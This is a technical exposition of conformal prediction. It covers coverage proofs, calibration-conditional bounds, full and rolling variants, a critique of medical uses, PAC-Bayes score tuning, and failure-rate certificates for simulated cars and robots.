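With α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The threshold is the highest score, 0.83, so a set contains every label whose probability is at least 0.17. Suppose the model gives diseases A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 for a new scan. Their scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, so the set is {A, B}. If A has a probability of 0.90 on a clearer scan, the other diseases share the remaining 0.10, so the set is {A}.

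With eight calibration cases, the rank would be 8.1 rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all the labels. A finite threshold therefore requires at least nine calibration cases at a target level of 0.1, and at least 99 at 0.01.

For 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 900.9, which rounds up to 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. Although 90% of the calibration scores are at or below the 900th, using that score as the threshold would give coverage of 900/1,001, or 89.9%, just short of the target.

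The same steps work when the label is a number. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) starts with the absolute difference between the label and the model's prediction as the score. If the model predicts a hospital stay of six days and q is four days, the output is the interval from two to ten days. Every interval has the same width, so if some stays are much easier to predict than others, their intervals can be wider than necessary. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes an alternative in which the model estimates a low and a high percentile for each input. The score is the distance by which the label falls outside that range, and is negative if the label lies inside. Calibration then widens or narrows all the ranges by the same amount, so they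 can still differ in width.

### Why the sets cover the true label

Let S_1, …, S_n be the calibration scores and S_{n+1} the score of the new case's true label. The set contains the true label exactly when S_{n+1} ≤ q. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

The argument uses exchangeability in one step. The developer fixed the model and the score function without using the calibration cases or the new one, so the same function scores all n + 1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too, so every order of the scores is equally likely. The new score's rank among all n + 1 scores is therefore uniform on the numbers from 1 to n + 1.

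The new score is at most q, the k-th lowest calibration score, exactly when its own rank is at most k. This has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up,

1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Coverage is exactly 90% with the nine cases above and 901/1,001, or 90.01%, with 1,000.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the accuracy of the model, but it requires the model to treat the calibration cases and the new case alike. If the developer also trained the model on the calibration cases, their scores would tend to be lower than the new case's score. The new score would then rank high too often, and coverage would fall below the target.

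If some scores are equal, the lower bound on coverage still holds, because a label whose score equals the threshold is included in the set. The upper bound can fail. For example, if every label always gets the same score, every set contains all the labels and coverage is 100%. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, describe a version that breaks ties at random and makes the error probability exactly α. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, practitioners usually leave out the random tie-breaking.

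### What a poor model costs

A predictor that ignores its input can still achieve the target coverage. For example, it might give each of ten possible labels a fresh random score between 0 and 1. After calibration on 1,000 cases with α = 0.1, each label, including the true one, has a score below the threshold with probability 901/1,001. Coverage is therefore 90.01%, as it would be for an excellent model, but the average prediction set contains about nine of the ten labels.

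A procedure can achieve 90% coverage without any data by returning all the labels 90% of the time and none the rest of the time. Readers can therefore learn nothing about a model from its 90% coverage unless they also know the size of the sets. For numerical labels, a poor model can produce very wide or even infinite intervals.

The example from the first section, a model with 30 errors on 1,000 held-out cases, shows how the prediction sets adjust. Suppose the developer uses those cases as a calibration set instead of a test set. The score is 1 minus the model's probability for the label, and no scores are tied.

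At α = 0.01, the threshold has rank 991, so only nine true labels score above it. The prediction sets for at least 21 of the 30 misclassified cases must therefore contain the true label. These sets also contain the wrong label that the model ranked first, because it scores lower than the true label. The error rate falls only because some sets now contain more than one label.

At α = 0.05, the threshold has rank 951, and 49 true labels score above it. The model misclassified at most 30 of these cases, so in at least 19 of them its first choice was right but the threshold excluded it. All the other labels score higher still, so the prediction sets in those cases are empty. The target allows more errors than the model makes, and the empty sets account for some of the allowed errors. Replacing an empty set with the model's first choice can only increase coverage, and Angelopoulos and Bates adjust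 one of their methods to avoid empty sets.

Conformal prediction fixes the error rate and lets the size of the prediction sets vary, so a weak model gets large sets. With a test-set or PAC bound, the same model gets a high upper limit on its error.

### Full conformal prediction

The split version reserves some of the labelled cases for calibration, which leaves fewer for training the model. Full conformal prediction uses all n labelled cases for both training and calibration. For each new input, the developer tries every possible label. Each time, the developer adds the input and the trial label to the data as case n + 1, trains the model on all n + 1 cases, and scores every case. The trial label goes into the prediction set if its score is no higher than the k-th lowest of the n + 1 scores.

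When the trial label is the true one, the n + 1 cases are exchangeable and the procedure treats them all alike. The rank argument then applies as before, provided the trained model does not depend on the order of its training cases.

The drawback is the amount of computation. With ten labels and 1,000 new inputs, the developer has to train the model 10,000 times. If the label is a number, there are infinitely many values to try. Zeni and colleagues explain a shortcut for ridge regression, a form of linear regression, where whether a value belongs to the set can change only at a limited number of easily computed points. Large neural networks in general have no such shortcut, so developers use the split version for them.

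Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, traces full conformal prediction to discussions with Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik in the summer of 1996. As a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, Vovk had studied the difference between independent and exchangeable sequences, but he thought the assumption of independent draws was too narrow to take seriously until he met Vapnik. Vapnik was working on support vector machines, classifiers whose decision boundary depends on only some of the training cases, called support vectors. In 1998 the three published a primitive form of the method that gave support vectors a score of 1 and all other cases 0. Conformal prediction with general scores followed in 1999, and the split version in 2002.

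### Does the guarantee apply to individual cases?

Zeni and colleagues argue that conformal prediction has two advantages over PAC theory. They consider PAC bounds too loose for most practical uses, and the comparisons in the previous section agree for bounds computed from training data. They also object that PAC bounds hold for the overall error and "not for individual predictions", while conformal methods attach a measure of confidence to each prediction. Their example is a doctor who wants to know how reliable the prediction is for one patient rather than for a group.

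The second argument is only partly right. The output does depend on the patient. One may get {A} and another {A, B, C}, and the larger set is a useful warning that the model cannot distinguish between three diseases. But the 90% is still an average over patients. Suppose 80% of patients are routine cases whose sets contain the true disease 97.5% of the time, and 20% are complicated cases whose sets contain it 60% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a doctor who reads "90%" next to a complicated patient's set would be badly misled.

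The review later acknowledges that coverage may be above the target for some inputs and below it for others. Guaranteeing coverage for each input separately generally requires further assumptions or uselessly large sets.

Other methods also give an output for each individual case. A classifier can report a probability with each answer, and a developer can compute a test-set bound on that classifier's error rate. The doctor then has an output for the patient and a guarantee for the population, as with a conformal set. Conformal prediction adds a way to convert the individual probabilities into sets with a chosen average error rate.

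According to the review, another advantage of conformal methods over held-out testing is that they do not rigidly separate learning from prediction. This is true of full conformal prediction, which can learn from each new case once its label is known, but split conformal prediction needs held-out data, as a test-set bound does.

### Conformal sets as hypothesis tests

A conformal set can also be seen as the set of labels that pass a statistical test. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, assign a trial label to the new case and test the hypothesis that all n + 1 cases are exchangeable. The p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the trial label's score. If the p-value is α or less, the test rejects the hypothesis and the label is left out of the set.

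In the nine-case example, disease B has a score of 0.75. Only one calibration score is as high, and B's own score also counts, so the p-value is 2/10 and B stays. Disease C's score of 0.85 is above all nine, so its p-value is 1/10 and C is excluded. Both results match the earlier ones. A coverage error is now a false rejection of the true label.

Classical results about tests then apply to prediction sets. One of them shows that conformal prediction is universal, meaning that any method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α for every exchangeable distribution must be a conformal method for some score. To see why, put any n + 1 cases in random order. The resulting sequence is exchangeable, so the method can miss the last label in at most a fraction α of the possible orders. A test that rejects the orders in which the method misses is therefore a permutation test at level α, and inverting it gives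 a conformal set. If the method ignores the order of the labelled cases, the test reduces to the rank rule above.

This result was already known, and Tibshirani and colleagues present their proof as a simpler derivation. In that proof, the score can record whether the method's own set misses the label, so even a method with huge sets is conformal, which makes the result a weaker endorsement than it may seem.

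Their optimality result is more useful for choosing a score. With a finite number of labels, the average set size is the number of labels times the probability that the test accepts a label drawn at random. The smallest sets therefore come from the test that rejects random labels most often while rejecting the true label at most a share α of the time. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful tests, the best score is 1/p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the true probability of label y given input x (or its density, if the label is a number). When the data are independent, this score with random tie-breaking gives the smallest average set of any method that guarantees coverage under exchangeability, at any sample size. Earlier work had mostly shown this only in the limit of large samples, though Tibshirani and colleagues credit two recent papers with closely related results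 for finite samples.

Conformal sets depend only on the order of the scores, and 1/p(y|x) gives the same order as 1 − p(y|x). The simple score in the nine-case example would therefore be optimal if the model's probabilities were correct. They are never exactly correct, so in practice the result is a reason to improve the model's probability estimates.

Minimizing the average set size can also conflict with what a doctor wants for an individual patient. In one example, a numerical label is harder to predict for some inputs than for others, and the efficient score shortens the intervals for the hardest inputs. This reduces the average length but also lowers coverage for those inputs.

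### What independence would add

The universality result applies to methods that must work for all exchangeable data. More is possible if the data are independent. Tibshirani and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coin tosses. Independent tosses of the same coin differ at most half the time, whatever the coin's bias, but exchangeable results can differ every time, as when someone shuffles two cards, one marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and turns them over.

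Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, uses this kind of gap to improve on split conformal prediction, which he calls by its older name, inductive conformal prediction. A conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), because the trial label's own score always counts. Vovk chooses a cutoff before seeing the scores. If all n calibration scores are below the cutoff and the trial label's score is above it, he replaces the p-value of 1/(n + 1) with

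n^n / (n + 1)^(n + 1) ≈ 0.37/n

Suppose each case has probability r of exceeding the cutoff, independently of the others. The chance that only the last of the n + 1 cases exceeds it is r(1 − r)^n. This is largest at r = 1/(n + 1), where it equals the new p-value, so that p-value is valid for every r.

With nine calibration cases, the lowest possible p-value falls from 0.1 to 0.039. At α = 0.05, split conformal prediction needs at least 19 calibration cases to exclude any disease, so with nine it would return all four for the first scan. If Vovk had set the cutoff at 0.9 in advance, his predictor would exclude disease D, whose score is 0.95.

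The new sets are never larger than the conformal ones and are sometimes smaller, so every split conformal predictor is inadmissible, in the decision-theory sense, when the data are independent. But the improvement changes only p-values that are already at their minimum, so the sets differ only at target levels below 1/(n + 1), where split conformal prediction returns every label. With 1,000 calibration cases, this affects target levels from about 0.037% up to 0.1%.

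The new p-value limits the chance that all the calibration cases stay below the cutoff and the new case then exceeds it. But once the calibration cases have all stayed below, the chance that the new case exceeds the cutoff is still r, which may be much larger than 0.37/n.

Vovk obtains gains over a wider range by fixing the sets before calibration. For example, the developer can make every interval just wide enough to cover the largest error on the training set, and use the calibration cases only to calculate a p-value for labels outside the interval. If k of n calibration cases fall outside their intervals and n is large, the conformal p-value is about (k + 1)/n. With one such case, Vovk's p-value is about 0.84/n instead of 2/n, and with seven it is about 4.47/n instead of 8/n. This method is less flexible, because the calibration data no longer affect the size of the sets. Vovk leaves open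 whether any predictor that improves on split conformal prediction in every respect is clearly more useful in practice.

The gain from assuming independence instead of exchangeability is also limited. *Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) measures the evidence against false labels with e-values, nonnegative numbers whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Any predictor that is valid for independent data can be converted into one valid for exchangeable data, and the evidence against false labels shrinks by a factor that averages at most e (about 2.72). No smaller constant works for all sample sizes. A further step makes the predictor conformal, also with a limited average loss. The loss for a particular false label can be much greater than the average.

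## Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

A hospital that uses split conformal prediction usually calibrates once. It labels 1,000 scans, computes a threshold and applies it to every patient until it recalibrates. The marginal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for the one it drew. If the scores in that set happened to be low, the threshold will be too low and the prediction sets will omit the true label too often.

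Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case that marginal coverage allows, in which the data have probability α of producing prediction sets that never contain the true label and otherwise produce sets that always contain it.

The hospital cares about calibration-conditional coverage, which is the coverage of the prediction sets built from the calibration set it actually drew. Many papers call this "training-conditional coverage". Let F(t) be the probability that a new case's true label has a score of at most t. If the threshold is q, the coverage is F(q). *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) notes that the average of F(q) over calibration sets is the marginal coverage. The hospital also needs to know how far F(q) can fall below that average.

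### Vovk's two bounds

Vovk answered it for the split version in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, which first appeared as a conference paper in 2012. He assumes independent cases, which is more than the marginal guarantee needs. His simpler bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set:

error probability ≤ α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The error probability, 1 − F(q), is the chance that a new case's prediction set misses the true label. For 1,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so coverage is at least 86.1% with 95% confidence.

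The proof counts calibration scores. Assume that no scores are equal, pick an error level E, and let t be the score that a new case's true label exceeds with probability E. The sets miss the true label more often than E only if the threshold q is below t. Since q is the calibration score of rank k, at least k calibration scores must then lie below t and at most n − k above it. But each calibration score exceeds t with probability E, independently of the others. The chance of an error probability above E is therefore

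Pr(K ≤ n − k), where K is binomial with n trials and probability E

With 1,000 cases the rank k is 901, so n − k is 99. A fixed threshold with an error probability of 12% would have 120 scores above it on average, and the chance of 99 or fewer is about 2%. Before the calibration set is drawn, the chance that E will exceed 12% is therefore about 2%.

This binomial probability is Vovk's second and sharper bound, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to it gives the square-root formula. The binomial bound is exact for continuous scores, and ties can only make the prediction sets more conservative. Vovk remarks that the calculation closely resembles the test-set bound, with n − k in place of the observed number of errors.

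### The Beta distribution of coverage

For continuous scores, the coverage F(q) follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the model. If S is the score of a random case's true label, F(S) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so F(q) is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. The mean coverage is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage from the previous section.

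With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, which has a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. The 5th percentile is 88.4%, so one hospital in twenty would get coverage below that. These figures do not depend on the model's accuracy.

As in the test-set bound, Hoeffding's margin is too wide because it ignores the lower variability of rare errors. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a version that takes this into account. Writing L for ln(1/δ), his margin is

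4L/(3n) + √( (4L/(3n))² + 2α(1 − α)L/n )

Vovk's paper already contained a bound of this type, with a margin of √(2αL/n) + 2L/n. The table compares the lower limits on coverage for 1,000 calibration cases at 95% confidence.

| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (Beta distribution) | 88.4% | 98.4% |
| Duchi | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| Vovk, with α in the margin | 87.0% | 97.6% |
| Hoeffding | 86.1% | 95.1% |

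Duchi's improvement over Hoeffding grows as α shrinks, but only when the calibration set is reasonably large. With 50 cases and α = 0.1, his formula gives a lower limit of 68.9%, which is worse than Hoeffding's 72.7%, while the exact value is 82.6%. A developer with one threshold and one calibration set has no reason to use either approximation, since software computes the exact value immediately.

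The approximate arguments are useful where the exact one does not apply. One of Duchi's proofs bounds the gap between the observed and true share of scores above a threshold, for all thresholds at once, and he extends it to thresholds that vary with the input. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* needs a similar argument because its method gives the calibration cases unequal weights that depend on the data. The threshold therefore has no fixed rank, and its coverage does not follow the Beta distribution above.

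### Choosing a stricter rank

A hospital that wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence can use a higher rank. The rank it needs is the smallest k for which the binomial formula, with E set to 0.1, gives a probability of at most 0.05. With 1,000 cases, k is 916, so at most 84 calibration scores may lie above the threshold, compared with 99 under the usual rule. This is the same as running split conformal prediction at a target level of about 0.085 instead of 0.1.

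| Calibration cases | Usual rank | Lower 5% point of coverage | Rank for 90% coverage with 95% confidence | Mean coverage at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74.1% | none | – |
| 50 | 46 | 82.6% | 49 | 96.1% |
| 200 | 181 | 86.4% | 188 | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 88.4% | 916 | 91.5% |

With 50 cases, the hospital must use the second-highest calibration score as its threshold. Coverage then averages 96.1%, well above the 90% target, and the sets are larger than the hospital would need if it knew the score distribution. With 1,000 cases, average coverage exceeds the target by only 1.5 percentage points, and raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only moves the threshold's rank from 916 to 929.

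Hoeffding's formula also gives a stricter rank, but it is stricter than necessary. For 1,000 cases it requires a target level of 0.061 and a rank of 940, and below about 150 cases it gives no usable target level. The exact calculation works with 29 or more cases. At 29, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the guarantee fails only if all 29 scores lie below the level that 10% of new cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.9^29, or 4.7%. The marginal guarantee needs only nine cases at the same target level, so a hospital with 9 to 28 cases can have only the marginal guarantee.

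This calculation is much older than conformal prediction. Bian and Barber trace it to work by Wilks (1941) and Wald (1943) on tolerance limits, which enclose at least a chosen share of a population with a chosen confidence. For example, a manufacturer who measures 29 randomly chosen components can be 95% confident that at least 90% of production lies below the largest measurement. Split conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to scores instead of measurements. Vovk shows that both his bounds follow from the classical results.

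Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, reached the same rule from learning theory. They treat the threshold as a single parameter to learn from held-out data and look for the smallest prediction sets that satisfy a PAC guarantee. Their algorithm finds the largest number of errors that keeps the binomial probability below δ, then chooses the threshold so that the prediction sets miss at most that many held-out labels. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this again gives 84 errors and rank 916. They say their bound can be shown to be equivalent to Vovk's.

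They also tried the VC bound. The class of possible thresholds has a VC dimension of only 1, which is a very favourable case for the bound. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used 20,000 held-out images with a target error of 1% and δ = 0.00001. The VC margin is about 3.5 percentage points, so even a threshold with no errors on the held-out images could not meet the target. The binomial calculation allows about 140 errors. The resulting sets were much larger for images that the network misclassified than for those it classified correctly, and their size depended far more on the target error than on δ.

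Park and colleagues also applied the method to visual tracking, treating each pair of neighbouring video frames as a case. The benchmark contains only 99 videos, and frames from the same video resemble each other, so the assumption that cases are independent is doubtful. If it fails, the binomial formula would overstate the confidence.

Some recent methods for language models make the same adjustment. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) starts with a guarantee that averages over calibration sets, then subtracts a margin from the target level to certify the rule the developer will deploy. Its threshold varies with the prompt, so the proof can't rely on a simple count of scores. It instead assumes, among other things, that the distribution of scores for any given prompt changes smoothly.

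### Why full conformal prediction can fail

Full conformal prediction has no separate calibration set, so the corresponding question is about coverage given all n labelled cases. Vovk's argument relies on one score function that stays fixed while the calibration cases vary. But in full conformal prediction, the new case affects both the fitted model and the threshold, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out, so each new case has its own model.

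Bian and Barber proved that, without further assumptions, coverage given the data can then be arbitrarily bad. An artificial learning algorithm shows how. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled patients, α is 0.1, and every patient record includes a random two-digit number. The algorithm adds up these numbers for all 1,001 cases, including the new one. To predict any case, it subtracts that case's own number from the total and looks at the last two digits. It returns an absurd prediction if they are between 00 and 07, and a sensible one otherwise.

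For every new patient, the subtraction leaves the same sum, that of the 1,000 labelled patients. In about 8% of labelled datasets this sum ends in 00 to 07, and every new patient then gets an absurd prediction. But the subtraction gives different results for different labelled patients, and only about 8% of them get absurd predictions. The score of rank 901 therefore usually comes from a sensible prediction, and the prediction set almost always leaves out the new patient's true label.

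Marginal coverage is still at least 90%, because the algorithm treats all 1,001 cases alike, but the failures are concentrated in 8% of the datasets. This cannot happen in split conformal prediction, because the developer fixes the model before drawing the calibration set. If the model makes absurd predictions for most new patients, it also makes them for most calibration patients, which raises the threshold.

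No one would choose to use this algorithm, but a guarantee for every algorithm has to cover it. Liang and Barber later showed that the guarantee holds if the algorithm is stable, which roughly means that removing one labelled case hardly changes the scores. The artificial algorithm is as unstable as possible, since one record can change every prediction. Duchi's statement that full conformal methods cannot achieve guarantees of this kind is true only without assuming stability.

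Stability is hard to verify for a large network, and the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. In experiments by Bian and Barber, methods without the guarantee had highly variable coverage when the learning algorithm was unstable. A hospital that wants a guarantee for its own dataset without studying the algorithm's stability should use split conformal prediction.

### Rolling conformal prediction

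*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) presents a method that avoids both the data split and the repeated training. It applies to models that learn from a stream of cases, such as a network trained in one pass or a language model that a developer keeps fine-tuning. The method uses each new case first as a calibration case for the current model, then adds it to the training data.

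The method decides whether a label belongs in the prediction set for case n + 1 by comparing it with every past case. For past case i, it checks whether the label scores higher than case i did under the model trained on cases 1 to i − 1. If the label scores higher in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n comparisons, the method drops it.

The usual rank argument fails because the scores come from different models. Cheng and colleagues show that the share of comparisons behaves at worst like an average of p-values. Such an average can fall below α with probability up to 2α, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − 2α for exchangeable data, however the developer trains the models. They also construct score functions whose long-run coverage is arbitrarily close to 1 − 2α, so removing the factor of two requires further assumptions.

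For independent cases they prove a two-level guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the stream,

error probability ≤ 2α + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (α²(n + 1)) )

The α² in the denominator makes this guarantee weak for small samples. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error probability is 97%, while Vovk's exact limit for split conformal prediction is 11.6%. The limit is still 32% after 40,000 cases and falls to 21% only after about six million. A version with ln((n + 1)²/δ) in place of ln(1/δ) holds at all times simultaneously, so a developer can use the data to decide when to stop training.

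In practice the method does much better than these limits. On simulated linear regressions with 200 input variables and 40,000 cases, average coverage over 100 streams was extremely close to the target. Cheng and colleagues explain this by a form of stability. If models after some early point rank most pairs of cases in the same order, coverage is close to 1 − α instead of 1 − 2α. This condition requires the whole sequence of models to stabilize as the training data grows, so checking that removing one case changes little would not be enough.

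### The medical critique

Labelled data are often scarce in medicine, which makes conformal prediction attractive because its marginal guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this guarantee can create an unjustified sense of safety.

They begin with the average over calibration sets, reading the 90% as a description of a clinic that draws a fresh calibration set before each round of predictions. This is correct, but the 90% can also describe many hospitals that each draw their own calibration set once, because the average coverage across them is also at least 90%. The marginal guarantee can therefore be meaningful to a regulator who oversees all the hospitals, although it gives little assurance to the patients of a hospital with an unlucky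 draw.

They add that clinics calibrate once or rarely, because experts have to label every case. Coverage for a single calibration set then matters most, and it can be far from the average if the set is small. They demonstrate this with a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types, two of them associated with cancer. They trained it on 10,000 images and then calibrated it many times, on separate sets of 10 to 200 images, with a target coverage of 90%. Of the 10-image sets, 19% gave coverage below 85%.

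The Beta distribution predicts this result without any images. With ten cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and coverage falls below 85% with probability 0.85^10, or 19.7%. The probability is 11% with 50 cases and 1.5% with 200. These probabilities depend on α and the number of calibration cases, not on the images or the network. A better model would give smaller sets but would not make low coverage less likely.

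Kladny and colleagues know of Vovk's two-level guarantee but consider it informative only for very large calibration sets. This is the weakest part of their argument, because they assess the guarantee only at the usual threshold, where it gives a lower limit on coverage below 90%. A hospital can choose a stricter threshold. With 50 cases, a threshold at rank 49 guarantees at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, and with 200 cases rank 188 does the same. Neither calibration set is very large for a clinical study. The stricter thresholds give mean coverage of 96.1% and 93.5%, respectively, which makes the prediction sets larger. Whether doctors can still use these sets depends on the model, and the hospital can check by looking at their sizes.

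The critique is right for ten calibration cases. Even setting the threshold at the highest calibration score guarantees only 74% coverage at 95% confidence, so a hospital that needs 90% has to label at least 19 more cases or include every label in its prediction sets.

Kladny and colleagues say their arguments do not generally apply to PAC confidence sets or to methods that control other kinds of risk with high probability. But Park and colleagues' PAC confidence sets are split conformal sets that use a stricter rank for the threshold. The objection is therefore to how people choose and report the threshold, not to conformal prediction itself. A hospital can answer it by stating the calibration set size and the confidence along with the coverage, as in "at least 90% coverage, with 95% confidence, from 200 calibration cases".

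### Tuning the score on the calibration data

All of these calculations assume that the developer fixed the score before using the calibration data. Developers may want to break this rule because the score determines how large the sets are. Suppose a developer tries 20 scores, calibrates each on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the one with the smallest sets. As with picking the best of 20 models on a test set, the chosen score may have done well by luck, in which case its threshold is too low. For the chosen score, the chance of exceeding the level t on a calibration case is no longer E.

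If the developer listed the 20 scores in advance, they can again restore the guarantee by dividing δ by 20. The rank for 90% coverage with 95% confidence then rises from 916 to 927. When the score has thousands of adjustable parameters, there is no short list of candidates, so developers usually tune the score on one part of the calibration data and set the threshold on the rest.

Sharma, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-Bayes Generalization Certificates for Learned Inductive Conformal Prediction*, use the same data for both. As in other PAC-Bayes methods, they fix a prior distribution P over the score's parameters and use the data to choose a posterior Q. For each set of parameters, they compute a conformal threshold at a stricter target level α′. Their bound then limits the error probability, averaged over parameters drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

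kl( (⌊(n + 1)α′⌋ − 1)/(n − 1) ‖ error probability ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(B/δ) ) / (n − 1)

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and kl(p‖r) = p · ln(p/r) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) measures the difference between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and r. B is a correction that grows roughly with √n. The first argument of kl is close to α′, so the error probability cannot be far from α′ unless the posterior is far from the prior. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds did not cover this setting because the threshold depends on all the calibration cases, so whether a set misses one case depends on the others.

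Sharma and colleagues use the inequality to limit how far the posterior may move from the prior, based on the gap between the stricter level α′ and the desired level α. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, calibrating at α′ = 0.05 allows a divergence of about 10, roughly the divergence from picking one score out of 30,000 with equal prior weights. The allowed divergence reaches zero at an α′ of about 0.067, whereas Vovk's exact bound allows 0.085 for a score fixed in advance, so the looser inequality requires stricter calibration even without any tuning.

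A second bound limits the average size of the sets on new cases, because coverage alone would not show whether the tuning helped. The limit is the average size on the calibration cases plus a margin that grows with the divergence from the prior and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The proof assumes bounded scores and a measure of size that changes smoothly with the threshold. The width of an interval can meet the smoothness condition, but a count of labels does not, because it jumps by one whenever the threshold passes a label's score. Sharma and colleagues use a smoothed count for training.

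They tested the method at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first task was to predict a number whose noise increases with the input. Ordinary split conformal prediction gave every interval the same width, so they trained a second network to vary the width. With 5,000 calibration cases, tuning on one part of the data and calibrating on the rest worked well, and so did the PAC-Bayes method. With 500, the network tuned on one part overfitted, and the PAC-Bayes intervals were tighter than those of both other methods.

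For the second task, they trained a network on clean MNIST digits, then calibrated and tested it on digits with added noise and random rotations. They used the calibration data both to adjust the network's final layers and to set the threshold. With 1,000 cases split in half, separate tuning gave larger sets than no tuning. The PAC-Bayes sets were about as small as those from separate tuning with Vovk's Hoeffding bound, or smaller. But separate tuning with Vovk's exact bound gave smaller sets than PAC-Bayes. These results are averages over only three random seeds.

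The PAC-Bayes method also needs a good prior. Sharma and colleagues obtained theirs by training on part of the calibration data, so in practice the method still needed a split, though it was less sensitive to where they made it. The guarantee is also for a randomised system, so to use it as proved, a hospital would store several sets of parameters with their thresholds and pick one at random for each patient.

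## Whether conformal prediction can certify a failure probability

Suppose an engineer wants to know the failure rate of a fixed system, such as a robot controller. This rate is the system's risk under 0-1 loss, and is distinct from δ, the failure probability of a bound. The engineer can run the system n times, count the failures and compute a test-set bound. Some groups have instead used split conformal prediction, relying on its calibration-conditional guarantee, but researchers disagree about whether the resulting certificates are valid.

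### One formula, two counts

Write U(j) for the exact binomial upper limit after j errors in n cases, at confidence 1 − δ. Vovk remarks that the conformal guarantee and the test-set bound both have this form and differ in the count they use:

- Test-set bound: the risk is at most U(k), where k is the number of errors observed.
- Conformal bound: the error probability of the prediction sets is at most U(m), where m = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ − 1.

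Here m is the number of calibration scores above the threshold set by the rank rule. It depends only on n and α, so the developer can calculate U(m) before collecting any data. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is 99 and U(m) is 11.6% for every model. With the same n and δ, the test-set limit is 4.1% for a model that makes 30 errors and about 32% for one that makes 300.

One limit can hold for every model because the prediction sets adapt. Applying the conformal method to the controller means scoring each failed run 1 and each successful run 0, then predicting the outcome of the next run. If at most m of the n runs failed, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set is {success}. If more than m failed, the threshold is 1 and the set is {success, failure}, which is never wrong but gives the engineer no information. The table shows the result for 30 failures in 1,000 runs.

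| Target level α, fixed in advance | Failures allowed (m) | Prediction set | Limit on the set's error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | {success} | 11.6% |
| 0.05 | 49 | {success} | 6.2% |
| 0.031 | 30 | {success} | 4.1% |
| 0.02 | 19 | {success, failure} | 2.8% |

The set {success} is wrong exactly when the controller fails, so its error probability is the failure rate. The set in the last row has an error probability of zero, whatever the failure rate is. An engineer who chose α = 0.02 would therefore have a valid guarantee of 2.8% for the prediction sets but no information about the controller.

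### Certificates for cars and robots

In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) studied a neural network trained to predict the starting states from which three simulated cars can avoid colliding. To check a region that the network labels safe, they drew starting states from it at random, simulated the cars from each one and counted the runs that ended in a collision. In one example, 731 of 3,684,118 runs did, so they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe.

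This is the test-set bound U(k), but they derive it in two other ways. One is scenario optimization, which finds a solution that satisfies randomly sampled constraints and bounds the chance that it violates a new one. The other is conformal prediction with α set to (k + 1)/(N + 1), so that the allowed number of failures equals the observed number. Their earlier method could certify only regions with no sampled collisions. Tolerating some collisions let them certify a volume about 45% larger, but lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%.

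Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a robot simulator as an elaborate random number generator. They run a fixed controller n times and bound its failure rate, average cost and high percentiles of cost. Their limit on the failure rate is again U(k), the Clopper-Pearson limit. They remark after the proof that it also follows from their percentile bound, which they adapted from conformal prediction. They take this to show that conformal prediction on success-or-failure data reduces to Clopper-Pearson.

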